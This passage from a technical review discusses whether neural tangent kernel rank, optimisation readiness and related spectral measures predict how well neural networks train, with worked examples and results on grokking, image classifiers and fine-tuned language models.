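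The classification example is consistent with this, because its zero eigenvalue depends on the output weights being exactly zero. With ten inputs, each input activates six hidden units. If every output weight were 0.01, the hidden weights would add 6 × 0.01² = 0.0006 to every eigenvalue, and K would have full rank. Training would then reduce the component of the error along s, but at first about 400 times more slowly than a component with eigenvalue ¼.

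The regression example holds throughout a region of weight space. Every hidden unit receives an input of −1 on examples 9 and 10, so a small change to the weights leaves all the units inactive there and the two rows of J at zero. The parameter-counting argument does not exclude this because ReLU is not smooth.

In both examples, the exact rank serves as a warning that requires no labels. A rank of 8 out of 10 means that some residuals cannot shrink to first order, but it does not show whether the task's residual is one of them.

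### Optimisation readiness

Wang and colleagues measure how well a network can learn a task by its k-step gain, the average fraction of the loss that k steps of stochastic gradient descent remove. To predict this gain, they propose optimisation readiness, the product of two numbers. Let ∇L be the gradient on the whole task and ĝ the gradient on a random mini-batch. Then

strength S = |∇L|² / L

reliability R = |∇L|² / E|ĝ|²

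where E is the average over mini-batches. R is 1 if all mini-batches give the same gradient and close to 0 if noise dominates. For the squared loss L = ½|r|², S is twice the weighted average eigenvalue in the table above, so readiness is zero for the task that the network cannot learn.

Readiness gives a lower bound on the gain from one step. Suppose that moving a given distance in weight space changes the gradient by at most β times that distance. The average loss removed by one mini-batch step is then at least

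η|∇L|² − ½βη² E|ĝ|²

The first term is the progress that a linear approximation predicts, and the second limits how much curvature can take away. Replace E|ĝ|² with |∇L|²/R and divide by L:

gain ≥ ηS(1 − βη/2R)

Wang and colleagues drop the factor ½, which weakens the bound slightly. Setting η = αR/β, with α between 0 and 1, then gives

gain ≥ α(1 − α)SR/β

The best choice, α = ½, guarantees a gain of SR/4β.

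They tested readiness on Slowly-Changing Regression, the bit-string task mentioned earlier, in which one of the fixed bits flips between tasks. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 5 units on 20 sequences of 1,000 tasks, saving a checkpoint every five tasks. They then computed each measure on 30 separate tasks and counted how often it put two checkpoints from the same run in the right order of k-step gain:

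| Measure | Uses labels | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | Yes | 98.7% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| 99% energy rank of the NTK | No | 76.5% | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| 99% energy rank of the Hessian | Yes | 73.4% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Entropy effective rank of the features | No | 69.8% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| 99% energy rank of the features | No | 68.9% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Share of active units | No | 67.1% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

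NTK rank did best among the structural measures, beating even the rank of the Hessian, which depends on the labels. Using the labels is therefore not enough if a measure only counts directions and ignores where the gradient points.

The scoring formula puts ranks at a disadvantage because it counts every tie as an error, and energy ranks are whole numbers, so two checkpoints often tie. If 20% of the pairs were tied, a score of 76.5% would mean that NTK rank ordered 96% of the remaining pairs correctly.

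The test also favours readiness because the gain to be predicted comes from very short training. At the learning rate of 0.001 used in the test runs, 100 steps give a training time of only 0.1. At a small fixed learning rate, the one-step gain is approximately ηS, so predicting it from the gradient comes close to measuring it, and the reliability R should add little. Results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. They ranked checkpoints trained on Permuted MNIST by their one-step gain on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Readiness ordered 97.1% of pairs correctly, strength alone 96.9% and the squared gradient norm 96.5%. The best measure without labels, the effective rank of the features, reached 88.9%.

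On 10,000 inputs, the kernel of such a small network cannot have full rank, so the exception for full-rank kernels does not apply directly. But repeated inputs have the same target and therefore the same residual, so full rank on the distinct inputs would prevent a stall.

On Permuted MNIST, where the networks had three hidden layers of 100 units, readiness ordered 90% to 91% of pairs correctly, and the effective rank of the features ordered 86% to 87% correctly. Wang and colleagues did not test NTK rank on this benchmark, so the large gap between readiness and NTK rank has been shown only for the very small networks.

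### Measures for tasks that are not yet known

Readiness requires labels from the task it predicts, which may not exist when someone must choose a checkpoint or a training method. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, argue that before a task is known, its gradient g could point in any direction. Progress on the task depends on gᵀKg/|g|², which can be as low as K's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. At a stable learning rate, worst-case progress is inversely proportional to the condition number, so the ideal kernel has equal eigenvalues.

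This argument supports the condition number more than rank as a label-free measure. Rosseau and colleagues want equal eigenvalues only until the next task arrives, because training should then adapt the kernel to that task. Their training method, which pushes the singular values of each weight matrix towards 1, preserved plasticity better than competing methods when networks memorised 200 successive sets of random labels for CIFAR-10. Such labels could require learning in any direction.

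Rank is better justified as an average over tasks. If the residual is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected value of rᵀKr/|r|² is the trace of K divided by n. In the regression example with ten inputs, one step with η = 4 would remove 80% of the squared error on average over random targets. The rank of 8 out of 10 therefore describes the network's average progress across tasks well, even though the network can make no progress on the task that Wang and colleagues chose.

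Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, also averages over labels, but draws them from the network's own predictions. The measure is the average squared gradient norm for these random labels, computed on synthetic images of coloured shapes. Cheng proves that, to first order, it gives a lower bound on how widely the predictions can vary after one small gradient step.

When labels are drawn from the predicted probabilities, the error p − y has mean zero and covariance Q, the matrix of softmax derivatives. The measure, which is the expected squared gradient norm, is therefore the trace of QK, where K is the NTK. This equals the trace of the Fisher matrix, so it adds up the eigenvalues instead of counting them. It falls as the classifier becomes more confident.

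Cheng tested the measure on a long sequence of two-class ImageNet tasks. With the overall trend removed, its correlation with average accuracy on the next ten tasks was 0.089, the highest of the five measures tested, but this accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The gradient norm on real task data, which does use labels, had a correlation of only 0.016. Labels may help little if they come from a different task than the one to be predicted.

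A second experiment compared ways of choosing a pretrained checkpoint for a forecasting task, using 120 random seeds:

| Method of choosing | Labels from the new task | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brief training of a new output layer | Yes | 0.1918 |
| Highest value of Cheng's measure | No | 0.1937 |
| Lowest loss on the pretraining task | No | 0.1952 |
| Fewest inactive units | No | 0.1960 |
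| Smallest weights | No | 0.1968 |

The standard choice is the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss. Brief training with the new labels improved on this choice, and Cheng's measure achieved a little under half of that improvement.

### Projecting the residual onto the eigenvectors

When labels are available, the residual's components along the eigenvectors of K contain more information than readiness does. Let s_i be the share of the squared residual along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i. If K stays fixed, the fraction of the squared loss left after t steps is

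s₁(1 − ηλ₁)²ᵗ + … + s_n(1 − ηλ_n)²ᵗ

Readiness depends on the average of the eigenvalues weighted by these shares, and that average determines only the start of the curve. Take a kernel with eigenvalues 9, 0.5 and 0.01, and full-batch training with η = 0.1. One task has 10% of its squared residual along the first eigenvector and 90% along the third, so its average is 0.91. A second task has all of its residual along the second eigenvector, so its average is 0.5. One step removes 10.1% of the loss on the first task and 9.8% on the second, which is the order readiness would suggest. But 100 steps remove only 26% of the loss on the first task and almost all of it on the second.

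*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) used such projections to explain why networks fit correct labels faster than random ones. On two classes of MNIST or CIFAR images, the correct labels lay mostly along the leading eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly across them all. Oymak and colleagues' division into information and nuisance spaces is a coarser version of the same idea.

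Projecting the labels onto the kernel's eigenvectors can give a different result from projecting the residual. The LGA score of Mok and colleagues is based on yᵀKy, which equals the squared gradient norm for squared loss only while the outputs are zero. Suppose the labels have equal components along two eigenvectors of a fixed kernel, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. The weighted average eigenvalue for the labels is 5 throughout training. For the residual, it drops from 5 to about 1 after three steps with η = 0.1, because training has almost eliminated the first component. Label alignment also depends on how the network was trained. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that with larger learning rates, more of the target lies along the final kernel's leading eigenvectors.

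On ordinary datasets, the kernel alone may predict the residual's components fairly well. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) measured the components of the labels and the residual along the kernel's eigenvectors, using five-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Except for the few largest eigenvalues, the squared component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ was roughly proportional to λ² for the labels and to λ for the residual. Both patterns held throughout training.

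Labels tend to have small components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and the case of two nearly identical inputs shows why. If the angle between the inputs is θ, the kernel's smaller eigenvalue λ is roughly proportional to θ, and its eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2. The labels' component along this eigenvector is (y₁ − y₂)/√2. If similar inputs have similar labels, y₁ − y₂ is at most proportional to θ, so the square of the component is at most proportional to θ², and therefore to λ².

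Given the pattern in the residual, one can predict the loss curve without labels by setting each share s_i proportional to λ_i. For the kernel with eigenvalues 9, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and η = 0.1, this predicts that 0.9% of the loss remains after 20 steps. An evenly spread residual would leave 41%, and one entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue would leave 96%. Marreddy and Liu found that a convolutional network's loss curve closely followed the prediction based on their pattern, while the standard bound based on λ_min hardly fell.

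They studied networks learning a single task. At the start of a new task, the residual also contains the outputs the network learned for the previous task, and those outputs may not follow the same pattern. Random labels do not follow it.

### Trial runs

Anyone who has labels for the new task can also train a copy of the network briefly and measure its progress. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, trained copies of small ReLU networks for 100 updates each and recorded the average reduction in loss. Unlike the kernel formulas, a trial run does not assume that K stays fixed.

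To check that the trial run could detect a known change, they used the scaling symmetry of ReLU networks, which alters the eigenvalues of K but not its exact rank or the network's outputs. In each hidden layer, they multiplied the incoming weights of a quarter of the units by ½, ¼ or ⅛ and the outgoing weights by 2, 4 or 8 to compensate. The results of the trial runs changed more with stronger rescaling. After subtracting the variation between repeated runs, the median change was 0.21 standard deviations for ½, 0.68 for ¼ and 1.45 for ⅛.

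Hofmann and Mäder report the size of these changes, but not whether learning became faster or slower. Either way, rescaling changes neither the exact rank nor the share of the residual along eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, so the two together cannot explain the changes.

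## Whether the kernel at one moment describes the rest of training

A rank measured before training describes the first step, and it describes later steps only if K stays roughly fixed.

If K only grows or shrinks by an overall factor during training, its eigenvectors and exact rank stay the same, and training speeds up or slows down. But if the eigenvectors change direction, or some eigenvalues grow faster than others, gradient descent may learn a component of the residual that it seemed unable to learn at the start.

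### What keeps the kernel fixed

The kernel stays nearly constant when the network can fit its targets with a very small change to its weights. This depends on the width, the scale of the outputs and the learning rate. A variant of the two-weight network shows the effect of each:

f(x) = αvwx

Here α is a constant that scales the output. Train the network on the input 1 with target 1, starting from v = 1 and w = 0. The kernel is α²(v² + w²). With very small steps, v² − w² stays at 1, and training ends when vw = 1/α. Because (v² + w²)² = (v² − w²)² + 4v²w², the kernel has by then grown by a factor of

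√(1 + 4/α²)

The factor is 2.24 for α = 1, 1.02 for α = 10 and 1.0002 for α = 100. A larger output scale keeps the kernel closer to fixed because the weights need to move less. A larger target has the opposite effect. With α = 10 and a target of 10, the factor is 2.24 again.

Increasing the width has a similar effect to increasing α. If the network has m such units and divides their sum by √m, the growth factor is √(1 + 4/m), so a width of 100 gives the same growth factor as α = 10. For large m the relative change is about 2/m, consistent with the rate that Lee and colleagues measured.

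Their theorem also requires a learning rate below a threshold. With α = 10, the initial kernel is 100 and the stability limit for η is 0.02. At η = 0.03, training with a fixed kernel would diverge, with the residual doubling at every step. In the actual network, the residual grows from 1 to 3.5 in two steps, but the weights move so far that the kernel falls to 12. Training is then stable, and the network fits the target with a kernel of about 20.

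Long training can also make the linear approximation fail. Samarin and colleagues point out that cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero, so the weights keep moving and must eventually leave the region where the approximation holds. They used squared loss partly for this reason.

### A kernel that grows 6,000-fold

Small initial weights can make the starting kernel especially misleading. Take f(x) = vwx again, with inputs 1 and 2, both targets equal to 1, and initial weights v = w = 0.01. The kernel's scale, v² + w², starts at 0.0002 and reaches about 1.2 by the end of training, when vw is near 0.6. The kernel grows about 6,000-fold while its rank stays 1.

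With η = 0.1, gradient descent gives the following values. The last column shows the epsilon-rank at a threshold of 0.069, which corresponds to the earlier budget of 1,000 steps.

| Steps | vw | Nonzero eigenvalue | Exact rank | Epsilon-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.014 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 0.595 | 5.9 | 1 | 1 |

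If the kernel had stayed at its initial value, learning 99% of the fast component would have taken about 46,000 steps, but it took only 22. The initial epsilon-rank of 0 implied that the network would learn nothing in 1,000 steps.

Starting with much smaller weights delays learning only slightly, because each early step multiplies both weights by about 1.3. From v = w = 0.000001, training takes about 57 steps, so a small early kernel does not show that a network is untrainable. If both weights start at exactly zero, however, both derivatives are zero, so the kernel is zero, its rank is 0, and gradient descent never moves the weights.

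The starting values v = 0.01 and w = −0.01 give exactly the same initial kernel as v = w = 0.01, and almost the same residual. But when the signs are opposite, each step shrinks both weights towards zero, and the network learns nothing. Any function of the initial kernel, such as its rank, condition number or trace, has the same value for both starts.

### Full rank and delayed generalisation

For networks trained on modular addition, the initial kernel correctly predicts that the network can fit its training data, but it doesn't predict what the network learns later. In modular addition, sums wrap around at a number p, as hours do on a clock, so with p = 12 the sum of 9 and 5 is 2. Small networks trained on this task often fit the training examples early but perform badly on new ones, then start to generalise after much more training, a pattern called "grokking".

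Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explain this delay as a slow departure from the initial kernel. In their regression version, each input is a triple (a, b, c). The target is p if a + b equals c after wrapping around and 0 otherwise, so there are p³ possible inputs. The network has h hidden units and squares each one's input:

f(a, b, c) = V_c1(Q_1a + R_1b)² + … + V_ch(Q_ha + R_hb)²

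Each number selects its own weights. For example, a = 3 selects the weights Q_13 to Q_h3.

**When the kernel has full rank.** The output weights V are enough to give the kernel full rank. Suppose the hidden weights Q and R are uniform random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². For two inputs (a, b, c) and (a′, b′, c′), each unit's output weights then contribute on average σ⁴ times

4[c = c′] + 0.8[a = a′, c = c′] + 0.8[b = b′, c = c′] + 4[all three equal]

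where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first three terms have no negative eigenvalues. On distinct inputs the last term is 4 times the identity matrix, so it adds 4σ⁴ to every eigenvalue. With h units, the smallest eigenvalue of the average kernel is at least 4hσ⁴.

A particular network's kernel differs from this average. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that it still has full rank with probability at least 1 − δ if

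h > 36ρ log(n/δ)

where ρ is the number of training examples that share the most common value of c. For a large random training set, ρ is of order n/p.

The kernel must be singular if h is below n/(3p), because its rank cannot exceed the number of weights, which is 3ph (each hidden unit has p weights in each of Q, R and V). This bound and the theorem's condition grow at the same rate, apart from the logarithm, but their constants differ greatly. For p = 47, the experiments' formula gives about 11,600 training examples. The kernel is then singular below 83 units, while the theorem requires more than 120,000 units to guarantee full rank with 99% probability. One experiment used a width of 4p, which would be 188 units here, so the theorem does not establish full rank for it.

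The initial kernel has full rank, so it can fit any training targets, but it generalises poorly because it contains no information about the order of the numbers. The initial weights for 3 and 4 come from the same distribution, and nothing marks 4 as the number after 3. Although 2 + 4 = 6 is correct and 2 + 4 = 7 is wrong, the kernel entry for (2, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 6) equals, on average, the entry for (2, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 7), because the two examples in each pair share only their first number.

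A kernel method with this symmetry must do equally well on every version of the addition table with the numbers renamed. It can combine only n functions, one for each training example, and these are too few to approximate all the renamed tables. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that there is a constant C such that, with fewer than Cp³ examples, the expected squared error is at least half that of always answering zero. The network's initial kernel therefore cannot generalise unless the training set contains a constant fraction of all possible inputs.

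After leaving the kernel regime, a network can generalise from far fewer examples. About p² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough if the network fits them with weights whose largest absolute value is close to the smallest possible. Mohamadi and colleagues construct such a network for any width of at least 8p. They do not prove that gradient descent finds one, but it did in their experiments, which used a tiny penalty on the largest weight.

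They also treat modular addition as classification, where the network receives a and b and has p outputs. The initial kernel needs on the order of p² examples to reach a low squared error, while the kernel after it has changed needs about p^(5/3). The difference is modest at realistic sizes. Their experiments used 2p^(5/3) examples, which is 55% of all possible inputs for p = 47. The lower bound applies to squared error, so the initial kernel might still classify correctly with fewer examples, even if its outputs are poorly calibrated.

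The kernel measurements support their explanation. In classification, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. A one-layer transformer showed the same pattern. In the regression version, they measured the kernel on 20,000 random inputs, and it changed orders of magnitude more after the fit than before.

Some of this change may be growth in the kernel's overall size, because the change was measured as the Frobenius norm of the difference from the initial kernel. But rescaling the initial kernel would not remove the lower bound, so generalising from fewer examples than the bound requires means that the kernel's structure must also have changed.

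Reducing the initial weights shortened the delay and eventually removed it, but also slowed training. Small weights have to grow before the network can fit anything, as in the two-weight example, so the kernel changes before the network has memorised the training set. The exact rank cannot show the transition to good generalisation, since a kernel that starts at full rank already has the highest rank possible on the training set.

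### How far the kernels of image classifiers move

The kernel of a network trained on images usually moves away from its initial value much sooner. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel of ResNet20 during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found similar results for other convolutional networks. They compared kernels by their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two Frobenius norms. It is 1 if one kernel is a positive multiple of the other.

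The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow and steady rate. The same slowdown occurred in a run with a constant learning rate, so reductions in learning rate did not cause it. The rapid phase also determined which region of low error the network would reach. When Fort and colleagues copied a network during this phase and trained the copies on differently ordered batches, the copies ended in separate regions, whereas copies made later ended in the same one.

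To find out when the kernel becomes good enough to complete the training, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and continued. Switching after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the initial kernel's error. Switching somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 matched the accuracy of normal training for the full 200 epochs. This comparison slightly favours the kernel, because they stopped the linearised runs at their lowest test error.

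A very low learning rate did not remove the early difference between linearised and ordinary training. Width and learning rate therefore both matter, and training an ordinary network slowly is not enough to keep its kernel fixed.

Samarin and colleagues compared networks with their linear approximations at initialisation, at several widths. The AlexNet results are for ten similar ImageNet classes, all snakes:

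| Network and data | Ordinary, training | Linearised, training | Ordinary, test | Linearised, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.8% | 92.9% | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide, MNIST | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 42.9% | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 94.1% | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet, snakes | 99.1% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 35.2% |
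| AlexNet, 4 times as wide, snakes | 99.2% | 84.9% | 57.0% | 39.2% |

AlexNet has about 60 million weights and 130,000 outputs to fit here, enough weights for its Jacobian to have full rank. But as with LeNet, the Jacobian's effective rank was far below the maximum. Samarin and colleagues suspect that this is why the linearised network trained so badly. If so, the initial effective rank was a good indication of how well the linearised network would train, but not of how well AlexNet itself would, since AlexNet reached 99.1% training accuracy.

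The initial kernel's disadvantage can also grow with the amount of data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found realistic settings in which a network's test error fell with more data at a significantly better exponent than the test error of either its initial kernel or the infinite-width kernel.

### Depth and initialisation

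Depth can make the kernel unstable even in a wide network. Seleznova (2024), in *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, reports the average change in the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network, relative to the kernel's size, during the first step of gradient descent. As depth grows, this change tends to infinity under chaotic initialisation and to zero under ordered initialisation. At the edge of chaos, it grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width, so doubling both does not make the kernel more stable.

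The kernel of a very deep network can thus stay constant only under ordered initialisation, where the infinite-width kernel also approaches rank 1 and fitting the data becomes extremely slow. Seleznova found that even with this initialisation, the structure of real networks' kernels changed during training as the kernels aligned with the labels.

### Kernels of fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained language model on a smaller dataset. The model's weights already work well, so they may need to move less than in training from scratch. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them.

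*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* followed the kernels of two models with 8 billion weights, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, as they learned to judge the sentiment of financial news with LoRA. The kernels changed in size, but their cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. The paper calls this "NTK-like" behaviour and proves that training then follows the initial kernel on a rescaled clock, up to an error. If the similarity is at least 1 − ε, the error in the speed of the outputs is at most

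η‖K₀‖ |g| √(2ε)/(1 − ε)

where ‖K₀‖ is the Frobenius norm of the initial kernel and g contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

Two kernels can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and very different ranks. Suppose the initial kernel has eigenvalues 9, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and training reduces the last three to zero. The rank falls from 4 to 1, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is 0.994. The error bound is also too loose to rule out such a change. For ε = 0.01 it is 1.29η|g| in this example, which is more than the initial kernel could move the outputs along any of the last three eigenvectors. The measurements are good evidence that the dominant directions stay fixed during fine-tuning, but they don't constrain the small eigenvalues.

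The dominant directions may be enough for some purposes. The paper used the initial kernel to choose 9,000 general examples to add to 1,000 from a specialised field. Llama3-8B-Instruct's average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 67.9% to 76.6%, compared with 69.5% for training ten times as long on the specialised examples alone. Part of the gain came from a simpler filter based on text similarity. Adding the kernel to that filter raised accuracy by 6 percentage points on legal contracts and by 0.4 to 2.2 points on the other three tasks compared.

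Shin and colleagues also use the kernel at the pretrained weights. They use it to estimate the value of each training example without repeated fine-tuning. On three tasks, keeping only the leading eigenvectors gave results comparable to the full kernel at suitable ranks, which suggests that most of the kernel's spectrum is unnecessary for this purpose. The comparison does not test whether the kernel stays fixed during training, because both methods are based on the same kernel.

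Fine-tuning does not always stay close to the initial kernel. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that earlier experiments by Malladi and others found cases where it did not. They therefore add a penalty, λ/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. For squared loss, they prove that the distance after training time t is at most

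2B|r₀| (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where r₀ is the initial residual and B limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights. Without the penalty the bound is 2B|r₀|t, which grows indefinitely. With it, the bound never exceeds 2B|r₀|/λ.

Their bound on the difference between the fine-tuned network and its linear approximation still grows with training time, so even with the penalty it guarantees a close approximation only for a limited time. A very strong penalty also prevents the model from learning the task. Where the linear approximation works well, they report a strong correlation between the kernel's eigenvalues and LoRA's performance, and use the condition number to predict that performance before training.

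Two other papers also suggest that the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that it does when training starts from pretrained weights and the network is wide enough. The proof covers transformer decoders, the type of network used in most language models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) tests lazy training empirically on LLaMA-3-8B. It also proves that the kernels for individual token positions are low-dimensional, so a kernel can be stable during fine-tuning and still restrict what the model learns easily.

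### Measuring the rank again as training proceeds

Those who use rank as a diagnostic can answer that they don't have to rely on the initial kernel, because they can measure the rank again at each checkpoint. The rank at a checkpoint is the number of independent directions in which the next small step can change the network's outputs, however much the kernel has changed since the start.

This defence is correct for one step, but the description can quickly become inaccurate. In the two-weight example that starts from v = w = 0.01, the increase in vw predicted from the initial kernel is 13% too small for the first step and too small by a factor of about 31 over the first ten steps. Measuring the kernel later would correct the error, but only after the network had begun to learn.

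*A Multilevel Stochastic-Gradient Neural Solver for Boundary Integral Equations* (Lu and Tsai, 2026) gives an example in which repeated measurement is useful. Lu and Tsai train a network to represent an unknown function on a surface, and the residual measures how far the network's function is from satisfying an equation. If A is the matrix form of the equation and K is the network's kernel, then AKA* determines how the residual shrinks, where A* is the adjoint of A, a counterpart of the transpose. They prove that the eigenvalues of AKA* differ from those of K only by bounded factors, however finely they divide the surface. Very uneven learning speeds must therefore come from K and not from the equation.

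The method trains on a coarse set of points first and then on finer sets. This changes both the weights and the inputs used to compute K, so a single measurement at the start would not reflect either change. The method tracks the spectrum of K at each level to identify which parts of the error the network can reduce next.

In ordinary networks, how long the kernel at one moment describes training depends on the stage of training. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the initial kernel to analyse early training without requiring an extremely wide network, and allows the kernel to change later. This early period can be short in practice. In experiments by Fort and colleagues, the kernel of ResNet20 changed most in the first few epochs. This early change is also why scores for untrained architectures can improve after brief training.

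In the most direct test of rank itself, Wang and colleagues used the rank at a checkpoint to predict progress over at most the next 100 steps, at a learning rate so low that the kernel probably changed little.

Later in training, a single kernel can describe a much longer period. Fort and colleagues used a kernel taken between epochs 30 and 90 to match the accuracy of the remaining 110 to 170 epochs. Seleznova likewise argues for studying the kernel near the end of training, when it has its final structure. In a simplified model, that kernel has one value on the diagonal, a second for pairs of examples in the same class and a third for pairs in different classes.

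With 1,000 examples in ten equal classes and the values 3, 2 and 1, this kernel has the eigenvalue 1,101 once, 101 nine times and 1 for the other 990. Training corrects the overall average first, then the class averages, and finally the individual examples. The exact rank is 1,000 throughout, but the eigenvalues give the order and speed of these stages.

These long horizons come from training on a single dataset. Fort and colleagues did not change the task after the kernel settled, so their results do not show how long that kernel would remain accurate if new targets moved the weights again.
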